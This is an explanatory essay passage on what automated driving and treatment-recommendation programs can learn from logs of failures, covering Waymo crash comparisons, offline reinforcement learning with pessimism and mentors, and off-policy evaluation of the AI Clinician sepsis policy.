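| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | Waymo's share ÷ human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
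| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.8 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 0.52 | 2.9 |
| All types, including others | about 1,024 | about 183 | 0.18 | 1 |

Waymo's cars had fewer crashes of every type in the table, but some types fell much more than others. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes almost disappeared, which fits Jang's results. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only about half, so they make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected with human drivers.

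The size of the reductions depends on how Waymo built the human baseline. The company adjusted it for where its cars drive, left out freeways, and raised it on the assumption that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the front-to-rear reduction would be 23% instead of 48%. Each crash type's share of the total would stay the same, because the correction raises every type by the same proportion.

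The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas, without correcting for under-reporting. It found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers. But front-to-rear crashes made up about 30% of the total for both, possibly because the study usually left out crashes in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Waymo's figures include any alleged injury, and minor rear-end collisions often lead to such complaints. It is therefore uncertain whether front-to-rear crashes make up a larger share when a machine drives.

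*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) seems to contradict part of this. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 automated-vehicle crashes in California with five human crashes at the same or a similar place and time. They reported that automated vehicles were 5.25 times as likely as human-driven ones to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.99 times as likely to crash while turning.

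But the comparison includes only crashes, so these odds ratios describe the mix of crashes, not the risk per mile. Suppose people have 1 turning crash and 9 other crashes per million miles, while a machine has 0.5 turning crashes and 1 other crash. The odds ratio for turning is (0.5/1) ÷ (1/9), or 4.5, even though the machine has half as many turning crashes per mile.

The dawn and dusk result is also fragile. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched the crashes by time of day, which leaves little variation in daylight within each group. Before matching, 3.5% of crashes involving vehicles with automation (including driver assistance) happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of crashes involving human-driven vehicles. The wider dataset also includes crashes that happened while a person was driving an automated vehicle. The automation was off in 72% of the cases in which an automated vehicle ran into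 the back of another car.

The studies do agree about cars leaving the road, which had an odds ratio of 0.02 in the matched comparison, the lowest of any factor. Jang points out that the results on turning are not directly comparable, because Abdel-Aty and Ding counted any turn by the vehicle, while Jang counted only crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path.

Single-vehicle crashes are good evidence of a driver's own mistakes, since usually nobody else is at fault, but automated vehicles have them less often than any other kind of crash. The human baselines include drivers who were drunk, drowsy or distracted. A machine avoids those failings without studying any crashes, so a large part of the human log records mistakes it would not make anyway.

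### The crashes that remain

A machine that avoids human mistakes has a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Suppose people have 100 crashes over some distance, 90 from their own mistakes and 10 from other people's. Over the same distance, a machine makes none of the 90 mistakes, avoids half of the other 10 crashes, and has 5 crashes from faults of its own, such as misread sensors. It has a tenth as many crashes as the human drivers, but half of its crashes have causes that the human log doesn't contain. As the machine avoids more human mistakes, the log covers a smaller share of its remaining risk.

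There are already some signs that automated vehicles' accidents differ from those of human drivers. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. This is likely because the software stops the vehicle when its confidence is low. The vehicle is then stationary where human drivers are nearly always moving, so human records contain few examples of what happens next.

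Other failures have no human equivalent. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) describes an earlier review of 114 automated-vehicle crashes, in which one of the most common types happened as the driver took over from the software, a handover that doesn't exist in an ordinary car. Software can also miss unusual objects. Sandhaus and colleagues cite a test in which programs that detect objects on the road had an average recall of only 12.8% when their training data held too few unusual cases. Newer programs may do much better, but a log of human crashes would not show which objects they miss.

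One of the best-known automated-vehicle crashes began as a human accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. Records of human crashes could have taught the software that a pedestrian may suddenly land in front of it. They would have helped much less with preventing the dragging, since few human drivers would pull over after hitting someone without first checking where that person was.

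Other people may behave differently around a machine than around a human driver. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an early study of twelve crashes, attributes only one to the automated car, which had wrongly predicted that another vehicle would give way. In most of the others, the human driver seemed to have expected the automated car to behave differently. Some people may test the cars on purpose. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* describes only one case, in simulation, of Waymo's car hitting another vehicle from behind. The other driver had cut in and braked immediately, apparently on purpose.

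The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers. That figure rests on 13 crashes, so the true difference could be zero, but it gives no support to the idea that automated cars provoke rear-end collisions by surprising the people behind them. Waymo's cars rear-ended somebody else 91% less often than human drivers did. Jang estimated that driverless cars rear-ended somebody about once for every eight times somebody rear-ended them. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every rear-end crash between them has one driver who hits and one who is hit.

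### Learning from the machine's own failures

If human records don't cover a machine's mistakes, engineers can log the machine's own. Its sensors capture the state and action at every moment, and every failure in the log is one the machine can make. A whole fleet of cars can also learn from one car's crash.

Companies could share more of these lessons despite their secrecy about crash data. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a shared virtual platform of dangerous road situations that would not reveal the software each company uses to handle them. There is some precedent for working together in PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a joint study of driver assistance by NHTSA, the research organisation MITRE and carmakers including Toyota, Ford and Honda.

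A few years of crash records provide very little evidence, though, about how automated vehicles cause catastrophes. By the end of 2024, Teoh and colleagues had found only 23 reportable crashes, across all companies, in which the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor. As far as the reports show, only two of these crashes seriously injured anybody, and none killed anybody.

The log has grown since then. By Jang's rules, 626 of the crashes up to August 2026 were serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for a reasonable person to report. If the proportion is the same as before, the automated vehicle was the main contributor to about 90 of them. A fault behind one in 50 such crashes has a 16% chance of not having appeared among those 90. A fault behind one in 500 has an 84% chance of not having appeared, and it could still be the one that kills somebody. NHTSA's *Incident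 Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* is a request to keep collecting the reports for another three years, which would add to the log but still leave out many rare faults.

Old records also lose some of their value when the software changes. Cruise accounts for 10 of the 23 crashes, and it stopped driving without humans on board in October 2023. Its cars also crashed in different ways from Waymo's. Among driverless crashes serious enough to report, 29% of Cruise's were side-on collisions and 17% were front-to-rear, compared with 17% and 30% of Waymo's. Much of that difference comes from where and when the two companies drove, but some could come from the software, so another company can't assume its cars share Cruise's faults.

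## The limits of learning without exploration

A log of a machine's own failures, like a log of human ones, covers only the actions taken, so it lacks information about actions that were never tried. Neither more records of the same actions nor a better learning algorithm can close this gap.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose queues of traffic often form just beyond a blind bend on a country road. The log records forty drivers who came round the bend too fast to stop. All forty braked, hit the last car in the queue and survived with serious injuries. None of them swerved through the hedge beside the road, and the log does not record what is behind the hedge.

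Now imagine two worlds. In one, the hedge hides a quarry, and any driver who swerves dies. In the other, it hides an empty field, and any driver who swerves is unharmed. The argument has four steps:

1. Both worlds produce the same log, because they differ only in what follows a swerve and nobody swerved.
2. The program learns only from the log, so it adopts the same policy in both worlds.
3. Swerving is fatal in the quarry world, and it is the only escape in the field world.
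4. No policy is therefore right in both worlds, and no learning method can guarantee the right policy.

Choosing at random does not help. If the program swerves with probability p, then

$$P(\text{wrong choice} \mid \text{quarry}) = p, \qquad P(\text{wrong choice} \mid \text{field}) = 1 - p$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the program makes the wrong choice half the time or more.

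More records of drivers braking and crashing would not show whether swerving is safer. If all forty drivers who braked in a situation crashed, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that braking there leads to a crash at least about 93% of the time. Four thousand crashes in four thousand attempts would raise that figure to 99.9%, but the risk of swerving could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

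A program can usually find out what an action does by trying it once, but this fails when the try can be fatal. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and a program with no other information can only guess which is which.

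Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, turn the two worlds into a proof. Their program faces T rounds, and in each one it either acts or abstains. Abstaining always scores 0. Every situation lies at distance T from the one situation the program knows to be safe. In the good world, acting always scores 1. In the bad world it scores 1 − LT, where L is the rate at which rewards can worsen with distance. While the program abstains, it observes exactly the same thing in both worlds, so it has no basis for deciding when to start. If it never acts, it gives up T points in the good world. If it acts even once, it loses at least LT − 1 points in the bad one. When a fair coin decides which world is real, the expected loss compared with the best choices is at least

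$$\min\left(\frac{T}{2}, \; \frac{LT-1}{2}\right)$$

With L equal to 1 and 1,000 rounds, that is 499.5 points, or about half a point per round. If the program were learning, its average loss would fall towards zero over longer runs, but it stays near a half.

### Knowledge from outside the log

Real programs usually have more information than their log contains. If a map shows the quarry, the field world is impossible and the program should brake. A model trained on large amounts of text would have learned that a hedge will not stop a car and that quarries are deep.

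General knowledge often changes the odds without showing which world is the real one. Physics can predict whether the tyres will grip and how far the car will travel beyond the hedge, but it cannot distinguish the two worlds because both obey the same physics. If 95% of the hedges in the area have fields behind them, swerving carries a 5% chance of death, while braking makes serious injury nearly certain. Even with the risk known, somebody has to decide how many serious injuries are as bad as one death, because the log cannot determine that.

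The program also relies on other people's exploration, because somebody had to look behind those hedges to get the 95% figure.

Much of learning theory avoids the problem of catastrophes by assuming that a program can recover from any error. Plaut and colleagues point out a less obvious version of this assumption, in which researchers compare a program only with the best it could have done in the states it reached. By that standard, a car that has driven into a quarry makes no further errors, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

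### Evidence from similar situations

Records from other places can help too. Suppose that at a second bend 300 drivers swerved through a hedge and none was hurt, so the risk there is probably below 1%. To apply this to the first bend, the program needs an assumption about how quickly risk can change between situations. If c(s, a) is the chance that action a leads to catastrophe in state s, a common assumption is

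$$|c(s,a) - c(s',a)| \le L \, \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

The right-hand side is a constant L times the distance between the two states. If the bends are 2 units apart and risk changes by at most 2 percentage points per unit, swerving at the first bend has a risk of at most 5%, which rules out the quarry.

The conclusion is reliable only if the measure of distance is. If the log describes a bend by its curvature, its width and the speed of the traffic, the two bends could look almost identical even though only one has a quarry. Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical example, in which a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. They argue that if the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the patient would place the two spots far apart. This is a reasonable definition of a good description, but a program also needs a way to detect a bad one, and a log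 with no swerves at the first bend contains no evidence of the problem.

### Pessimism

When neither outside knowledge nor similar cases settle the question, the program still has to do something. Pessimism gives it a rule for choosing while the doubt remains. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, state the rule for a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1. The program picks the action with the highest score, where

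$$\text{score}(a) = \hat{r}(a) - b(a), \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\,N(a)}}$$

Here r̂(a) is the average reward in the log after action a, N(a) is the number of times a appears in the log, and k is the number of possible actions. The penalty b(a) shrinks with the square root of N(a), so quadrupling the number of records halves it. δ is the accepted chance that some estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. An action that nobody tried gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.

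For the junction with a million approaches, the reward is 1 for arriving safely and 0 for a crash, and δ is 5%. The coverage condition below explains the last column.

| What the driver does | Times in the log | Average reward | Penalty | Score | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes early | 990,000 | 0.99999 | 0.0016 | 0.998 | 1.01 |
| Keeps speed | 9,900 | 0.999 | 0.016 | 0.983 | 101 |
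| Swerves onto the shoulder | 100 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 10,000 |
| Reverses | 0 | set to 0 | 1 | −1 | infinite |

The program correctly brakes early, and the clean record of the 100 swerves no longer misleads it. But nearly all of the difference between the scores comes from the penalties. The true risks of braking early and keeping speed differ by about 0.001, while their penalties differ by more than 0.014.

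This matters if the most common action is not the safest. Suppose 990,000 drivers had kept their speed and 9,900 had braked early, with the same risks as before. Keeping speed would score about 0.997 and braking early 0.984, so the program would choose the action that is 100 times as dangerous. It would keep doing so until the log included roughly 380,000 drivers who braked early. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that as the penalty gets heavier, the rule turns into copying the most common action.

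The formula suits rewards that vary a lot, such as whether a customer clicks on an advertisement, but it is crude for very rare crashes. A penalty designed for rare events works better. By the rule of three, 9,900 uneventful approaches with early braking would put the risk of braking early below about 0.03%, well under the 0.1% risk of keeping speed.

### What the guarantee requires

Pessimism comes with a guarantee that needs only a few steps to derive. Suppose every estimate is within its penalty of the truth, and let â be the action the program picks. Its true reward r(â) is at least its score. Its score is at least the score of any other action a, because the program picked the highest. And the score of a is at most 2b(a) below the true reward of a. Therefore

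$$r(\hat{a}) \ge r(a) - 2\,b(a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The program does nearly as well as any action that appears many times in the log, because such actions have a small penalty. At the junction, it is at most 0.0032 worse than braking early. This is a weak guarantee against crashes, since it would allow a risk of about 0.32%, more than 300 times the true risk of braking early.

For a sequence of decisions, a count for each action is not enough, because each action changes which states come next. The guarantee then depends on a *coverage condition*. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy π would spend in state s taking action a, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the log made up of that pair. The condition is that some finite number C satisfies

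$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

A policy that always brakes early at the junction has a ratio of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. One that always swerves has a ratio of 10,000, and one that always reverses has an infinite ratio and so no guarantee. The possible shortfall grows with the square root of C/n, where C is the ratio and n is the number of records. A policy with a ratio of 100 therefore needs a log 100 times as long as a policy with a ratio of 1 to get the same guarantee.

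Pessimism greatly reduces how much the log must cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains that a program that relies on plain averages needs good coverage of every policy it might choose, since a lucky record for any of them can make a bad policy look good. Such coverage is often impossible. If each of the 10²⁵ or more possible sequences of sepsis treatment led to a different state, any log would have a coverage ratio of 10²⁵ or higher for at least one of them. A pessimistic program needs good coverage of only one good policy, and it will do about as well as that policy without being told which one it is.

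In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved for one class of problems that the pessimistic policy is the "best effort" a given log allows, apart from factors that depend on the size of the problem, so a cleverer method could not learn much more from the same records.

### When every logged action ends badly

The forty drivers at the bend do not provide coverage of one good policy. Let the reward be 1 for escaping unharmed, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for death. With two possible actions, braking has an average reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.23, so it scores 0.27. Swerving scores −1, so the program brakes, as though the quarry were real. Braking is defensible when the alternative might be death, but in the field world it injures everybody who comes round the bend too fast.

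Suppose instead that all forty drivers died. Braking now scores −0.23 and swerving still scores −1, so the program brakes again. This time the choice is indefensible if nobody else is at risk, because swerving cannot be worse for the driver than certain death. After 4,000 deaths, the score for braking rises to −0.02 because the penalty shrinks as evidence accumulates. A designer could stop scores from falling below 0, the worst possible reward, but then the two actions would tie and the program would need another way to choose.

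The guarantee holds throughout, but it only ensures that the program will do about as well as the policies in the log, and all forty drivers in the log died.

In theoretical comparisons, *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) also finds that pessimism does better than optimism, which favours uncertain actions, when the logged choices were already nearly optimal. A file of fatal crashes is nearly the opposite case because it mostly records bad choices.

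Pessimism works when the log contains a safe action for every state the program reaches, and the program can partly control which states it reaches. If the log also included drivers who slowed down before the bend and stopped behind the queue, a pessimistic program could copy them and never have to choose between braking and swerving. Records of ordinary careful driving on the approach would therefore help the program more than records of another forty crashes.

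### Safe behaviour from the wrong rewards

How a log was collected can matter more than the rewards in it. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained programs on standard offline datasets after setting every reward to zero, drawing the rewards at random, or reversing the sign of the true rewards. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward without falling. On several datasets, programs trained on wrong rewards hopped better than both the policy that had produced the log and a clone of it. They also stayed upright for longer, although they were not rewarded for it. In a few cases they beat programs trained on the correct rewards. The study covered about 16,000 trained programs and dozens of datasets.

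The result is especially odd when the rewards are reversed, because the program loses points for every good hop and could end the penalties by falling over at once. The simulator had stopped each recording when the robot fell, so the log contained nothing about what happens afterwards. A pessimistic program treats anything outside the log as the worst case, and staying upright was the only way to remain inside it. The researchers call this tendency a survival instinct. In the runs with wrong rewards, they had also deleted the final step of each fall, so the programs avoided falling without any completed falls in their data.

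A small grid world, where the aim is to reach a key without touching lava, shows the same mechanism. Recordings that touched lava ended early, while a robot that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic program headed for the key with any of the three wrong rewards, but a clone of the recorded behaviour failed.

The effect disappears when the recordings lack this pattern. For a simulated running robot, every recording lasted 1,000 steps however badly the robot ran, and programs trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the logged behaviour. Rewards also mattered more in datasets that mixed many kinds of behaviour, because a program could stay within the logged behaviour in many ways, some of them bad.

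Li and colleagues also proved that if the log contains only safe states, and some safe policy never leaves those states, a sufficiently pessimistic program will very probably stay safe whatever the rewards. They tested this on a set of safety benchmarks by deleting every step that carried a safety penalty and running ordinary offline methods on the rest. These methods did about as well as the best specialised safety methods, which used all the data, except on tasks that involved driving in circles. They describe these results as preliminary.

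A log of accidents reverses this pattern. The hopping robot avoided falls because they led to situations outside its log. A crash log contains the crashes, so a pessimistic program treats them as familiar, and only a correct penalty steers it away. If the penalty is missing or falls on the wrong action, the survival instinct offers no protection. Li and colleagues warn that when the data is biased against what the user wants, even the right rewards may not produce the right behaviour.

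Deleting the crashes from a crash file would not fix this. It would leave forty approaches to the bend that all stop abruptly, and the log would contain no example of how to continue. The safety result needs at least one safe policy in the data, so someone would have to add recordings of people who got through. With those recordings, pessimism alone might keep the program away from some dangers. Crash records with correct penalties would then matter most for dangers within the range of normal driving.

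### Asking for help

A program that may interact with the world a little can escape the two-worlds argument by asking somebody who knows which world it is in. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a program that starts with no log at all. In each round it sees a situation, and it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each choice has some chance μ of getting through the round without a catastrophe, and multiplying these chances gives the probability of surviving all T rounds. The program's *regret* is how far it falls short of the mentor:

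$$\text{regret} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(\text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(\text{program's action})$$

The aim is for the regret to approach zero as T grows, while the program asks in a shrinking share of rounds. This is much stricter than the usual aim in learning theory, which is for the average error per round to approach zero. A fleet with one fatal crash in every million trips has a tiny average error, but a fatal crash is still almost certain over enough trips.

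Their first result is that a program that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if similar situations carry similar risks and the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, and the right action in one section gives no hint about the right action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and a wrong action adds at most 1 in 20,000 to the risk. A program that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrongly in about half of them. Together, these wrong guesses reduce its chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all the rounds to less than 1 in 70,000.

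The positive result also assumes that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The mentor's policy must belong to a known set of candidates, and a program must be able to learn which candidate is right in a setting without catastrophes. The method keeps a weight for each candidate, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and usually follows a candidate with a high weight. But if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the proposed action, it asks the mentor before acting.

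The program makes fewer mistakes as it learns, and it asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations so that each mistake adds little risk. If it departs from the mentor's choice 200 times, each time in a situation familiar enough that the error adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the risk of catastrophe, the total added risk is at most 0.2%. Plaut and colleagues proved that this total approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

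The 2025 paper extended the theorem to settings in which actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the program after a mistake. In these settings the program also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, which it could not do through caution alone. According to the paper, this may be the first formal proof that a program can avoid catastrophe and earn high reward while gradually becoming self-sufficient.

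The price is a very large number of questions. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limit on questions grows roughly as

$$T^{\,(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

Leaving out constant factors, which could be large, a million rounds would give:

| Numbers that describe a situation | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 50 | 87% |

Guillen-Perez's driving state uses more than 50 numbers for the nearest road users alone. These are worst-case limits. A real program might need far fewer questions, but that does not follow from the theorem.

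Plaut and colleagues suggest that a log could help, because the program would not have to ask about situations the log already covers. They leave this for future work. Accident records would probably be less useful than records of competent driving, because the method needs to know what a good mentor would do in each situation, and an accident record shows what somebody did before a crash.

The program also has to recognise unfamiliar situations without error, which no existing detector can do, and it can be only about as good as its mentor. If the mentor would have braked at the bend like the forty drivers, asking for help leads to the same crash. Plaut and colleagues describe one way round this second limit, from earlier work by Kosoy (2019). If the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, a program can eventually do better than the mentor's average, because the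 mentor has in effect done the exploring for it.

Lack of time is a more basic obstacle to asking for help on the road. An automated driver that has just come round a blind bend can't stop to consult anybody, so it has to ask earlier, perhaps by requesting that a human take over before the road gets difficult. A treatment recommender can more easily ask a doctor.

Liaw and Plaut removed the mentor and gave the program a safe way to abstain instead. Their program acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and only where its evidence does not already show that acting is harmful. The region is larger when the program has more rounds ahead of it. If situations come from a fixed source, the average loss per round approaches zero, though again slowly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. The method suits a program that can decline a task, such as one that recommends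 a dose only when the patient resembles earlier ones. It does not suit a car that is already too close to the queue, because the car has no safe way to abstain.

### Exploring with protection

Earlier work let programs explore but tried to stop the worst actions. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. A second program learned from the person's decisions and later took over. It prevented all catastrophes when they were easy to recognise, but let some through in a more complicated game. The researchers estimated that harder tasks would need an impractical amount of human supervision.

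Logged failures can partly replace a supervisor. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gave a program records of failures before it began to explore. The program learned from them to estimate how likely each action was to lead to another failure, and it kept updating these estimates as it explored. One policy pursued the task's goal, and a second took over to steer back to safety whenever the estimated danger passed a threshold.

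The researchers compared the method with five others on six simulated tasks and on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles. They measured the ratio of successes to failures. Their method's ratio was at least twice the next best in simulation and about three times the next best on the physical robot. That is a large gain from records that a team can collect beforehand, but the robot still failed sometimes while it learned. A threefold improvement is valuable for a robot arm that can try again after knocking something over, but it would not make it acceptable to test swerving on a public road.

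As in the robot-navigation study, the failures came from the same kind of robot. Human crash records would give rougher estimates of danger, so a designer would have to set a lower threshold.

Exploration does not require trying the dangerous action. At the bend, the two worlds differ only in what is behind the hedge, and an engineer could walk over and look.

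## Testing a learned policy on the same records

A new treatment policy is hard to check directly. Whoever decides whether to use it on patients often has no evidence except a log like the one it learned from. *Off-policy evaluation* means using records of decisions made by someone else to estimate how a new policy would perform.

Testing a new policy on logged records is harder than testing predictions of outcomes. If a program predicts which patients will die under existing care, researchers can check it against a log that records whether each patient died. But the log shows the results of a new policy only for patients whose doctors made the same decisions the policy would have made. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing which patients get the new policy. Apart from the policy, the groups then differ only by chance, even in factors nobody recorded, so researchers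 can measure the policy's effect by comparing the groups' outcomes.

### Weighting the histories that match

The usual method is *importance weighting*, the same correction that recovers a normal crash rate from tests in dangerous simulated traffic. Suppose doctors give a drug to one in five patients in some condition, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each treated patient in the log then counts as five, and the untreated patients count as zero. When a history contains several decisions, the weights multiply:

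$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i R_i$$

π is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, and π_b is the probability that the doctors would. N is the number of patients, and patient i has T decisions and a total reward R. The estimate is right on average if π_b is correct and there is no unrecorded confounding.

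The estimate from a single log can still be far from that average. Suppose each patient's history contains 20 decisions, with a 50% chance at each that the doctor chose what the new policy would have chosen. The chance that all 20 match is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Among the 19,611 sepsis patients used for dead-end discovery, the expected number of matching histories would be about 0.02. Usually there would be none, and the estimated survival rate would be zero however good the policy was. If one patient did match and survived, that patient would count as 1,048,576 people, and the estimated survival rate would be about 5,300%.

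Weighted importance sampling prevents such absurd results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which keeps the estimated survival rate between 0% and 100%. If only one patient matches, though, the estimate can only be 0% or 100%.

The *effective sample size* shows how many patients an estimate really depends on:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

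Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 91 and the other nine have weights of 1, the effective sample size falls to 1.2.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured how much of a real log is usable for testing a learned policy. They learned a sepsis treatment policy from most of a group of 19,275 intensive-care patients and tested it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 test patients had a weight above zero. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 test patients.

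The 25 patients also had unusually short histories, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for the whole group. Short histories match more often because they contain fewer decisions that could differ. If each decision has a 50% chance of matching, a history of four decisions matches completely one time in 16, and a history of 13 decisions one time in 8,192.

Analysts also have to estimate the doctors' probabilities. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) compares the scores of two sepsis policies under four different models of how doctors choose. Small errors in such a model multiply too. If the true probability of each recorded choice is 50% and the model estimates 45%, the weight after 20 decisions is about eight times too large.

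Policies that stay close to existing practice are much easier to evaluate, and Gottesman and colleagues recommend them for that reason. If doctors agreed with a policy on 95% of decisions, about 36% of histories with 20 decisions would match it at every decision, or about 7,000 of the 19,611 patients. But such a policy would change only one decision in 20, which limits how much it could improve on the doctors.

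### Rare harms and modelled patients

The shortage is worse for rare catastrophes, because the few matching histories may not include any. Suppose a new policy would cause a fatal reaction in one patient in 1,000. The chance that 25 matching patients include such a death is about 2.5%. If they include none, the rule of three shows only that the risk is probably below 12%. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 matching histories without such a death. If 25 in every 3,855 patients match, the log would need about 460,000 patients. Harm that builds up slowly, such as organ damage from too much fluid, is even harder to detect because the matching histories are mostly short.

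The alternative is to build a model of how patients respond to treatment and run the new policy in it. The model uses every recorded step, so its estimates vary much less from one sample to another. However, they are biased, because the model has little data on treatments that doctors rarely gave. A policy that learned from the same model will also favour treatments whose benefits the model overestimates.

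Gottesman and colleagues found a clear case of this. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100, and discounted later rewards. The doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would have been worth about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was 70. A policy could reach that value only if every patient survived and left intensive care in about half the usual time.

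Some methods use importance weights to correct a model's predictions. Under one of these, the learned policy scored higher than the doctors. When the researchers used weighting without a model, that advantage disappeared, and a policy of never treating anyone seemed to do best.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the AI Clinician, the best-known treatment policy of this kind. Every four hours it sorted a patient into one of 750 states and recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers trained 500 versions on records from the Boston hospital, chose the best one using other Boston patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

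The AI Clinician scored 84.5 on a scale from −100 to +100, and the doctors scored 56.9. A score of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of at most about 8%, but 16.4% of those patients died in hospital. The paper notes that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. Halving deaths by adjusting the doses of two familiar treatments would be extraordinary, so the size of the improvement was a reason to doubt the score.

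Komorowski and colleagues also reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose doses had matched the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues had shown a few months earlier that this pattern can be meaningless. They found it for their learned policy, but also for a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients tend to get larger doses and die more often (confounding by severity), so deaths rise with the gap between the dose a patient received and a recommendation of zero, even though zero is terrible advice for the sickest patients.

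The policy of never treating anybody scores well for a similar reason. Only patients who received neither treatment match it, and they are healthier than the rest. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that doctors rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so most of the deaths get almost no weight when the policy being evaluated withholds it. The researchers decided not to use off-policy evaluation.

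Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the AI Clinician paper contained the same warning sign. Giving no drugs had scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that a death may not count against a policy if the policy recommended something different from what the doctor did, so the policy isn't graded on the hard cases.

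They also rebuilt the program using data from 5,366 patients, and described one whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the rebuilt program recommended no treatment. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) fairly objected that the rebuilt program was a different model, trained on a small group of patients who had all received both treatments, and that one patient proves nothing.

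The reply is less convincing about the scores. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the score for giving no drugs came from the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a good answer to the suspicion that it scored well by withholding drugs, but it doesn't show that the patients who matched it were typical. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. But 5% is very low for this purpose, because at that rate only one history in 8,000 matches three decisions in a row.

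The recommendations may also depend on arbitrary choices in the analysis. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point. The policies learned from the later sortings agreed with the first policy on 26% of treatments.

Komorowski and colleagues had called for prospective tests from the start, and in their reply they described the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly. The dispute did produce an easy safeguard, which is to score some obviously bad policies with the same method. If a policy of never treating anybody scores well, nobody should trust the method's score for a more plausible policy.

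### Treatment policies in 2025 and 2026

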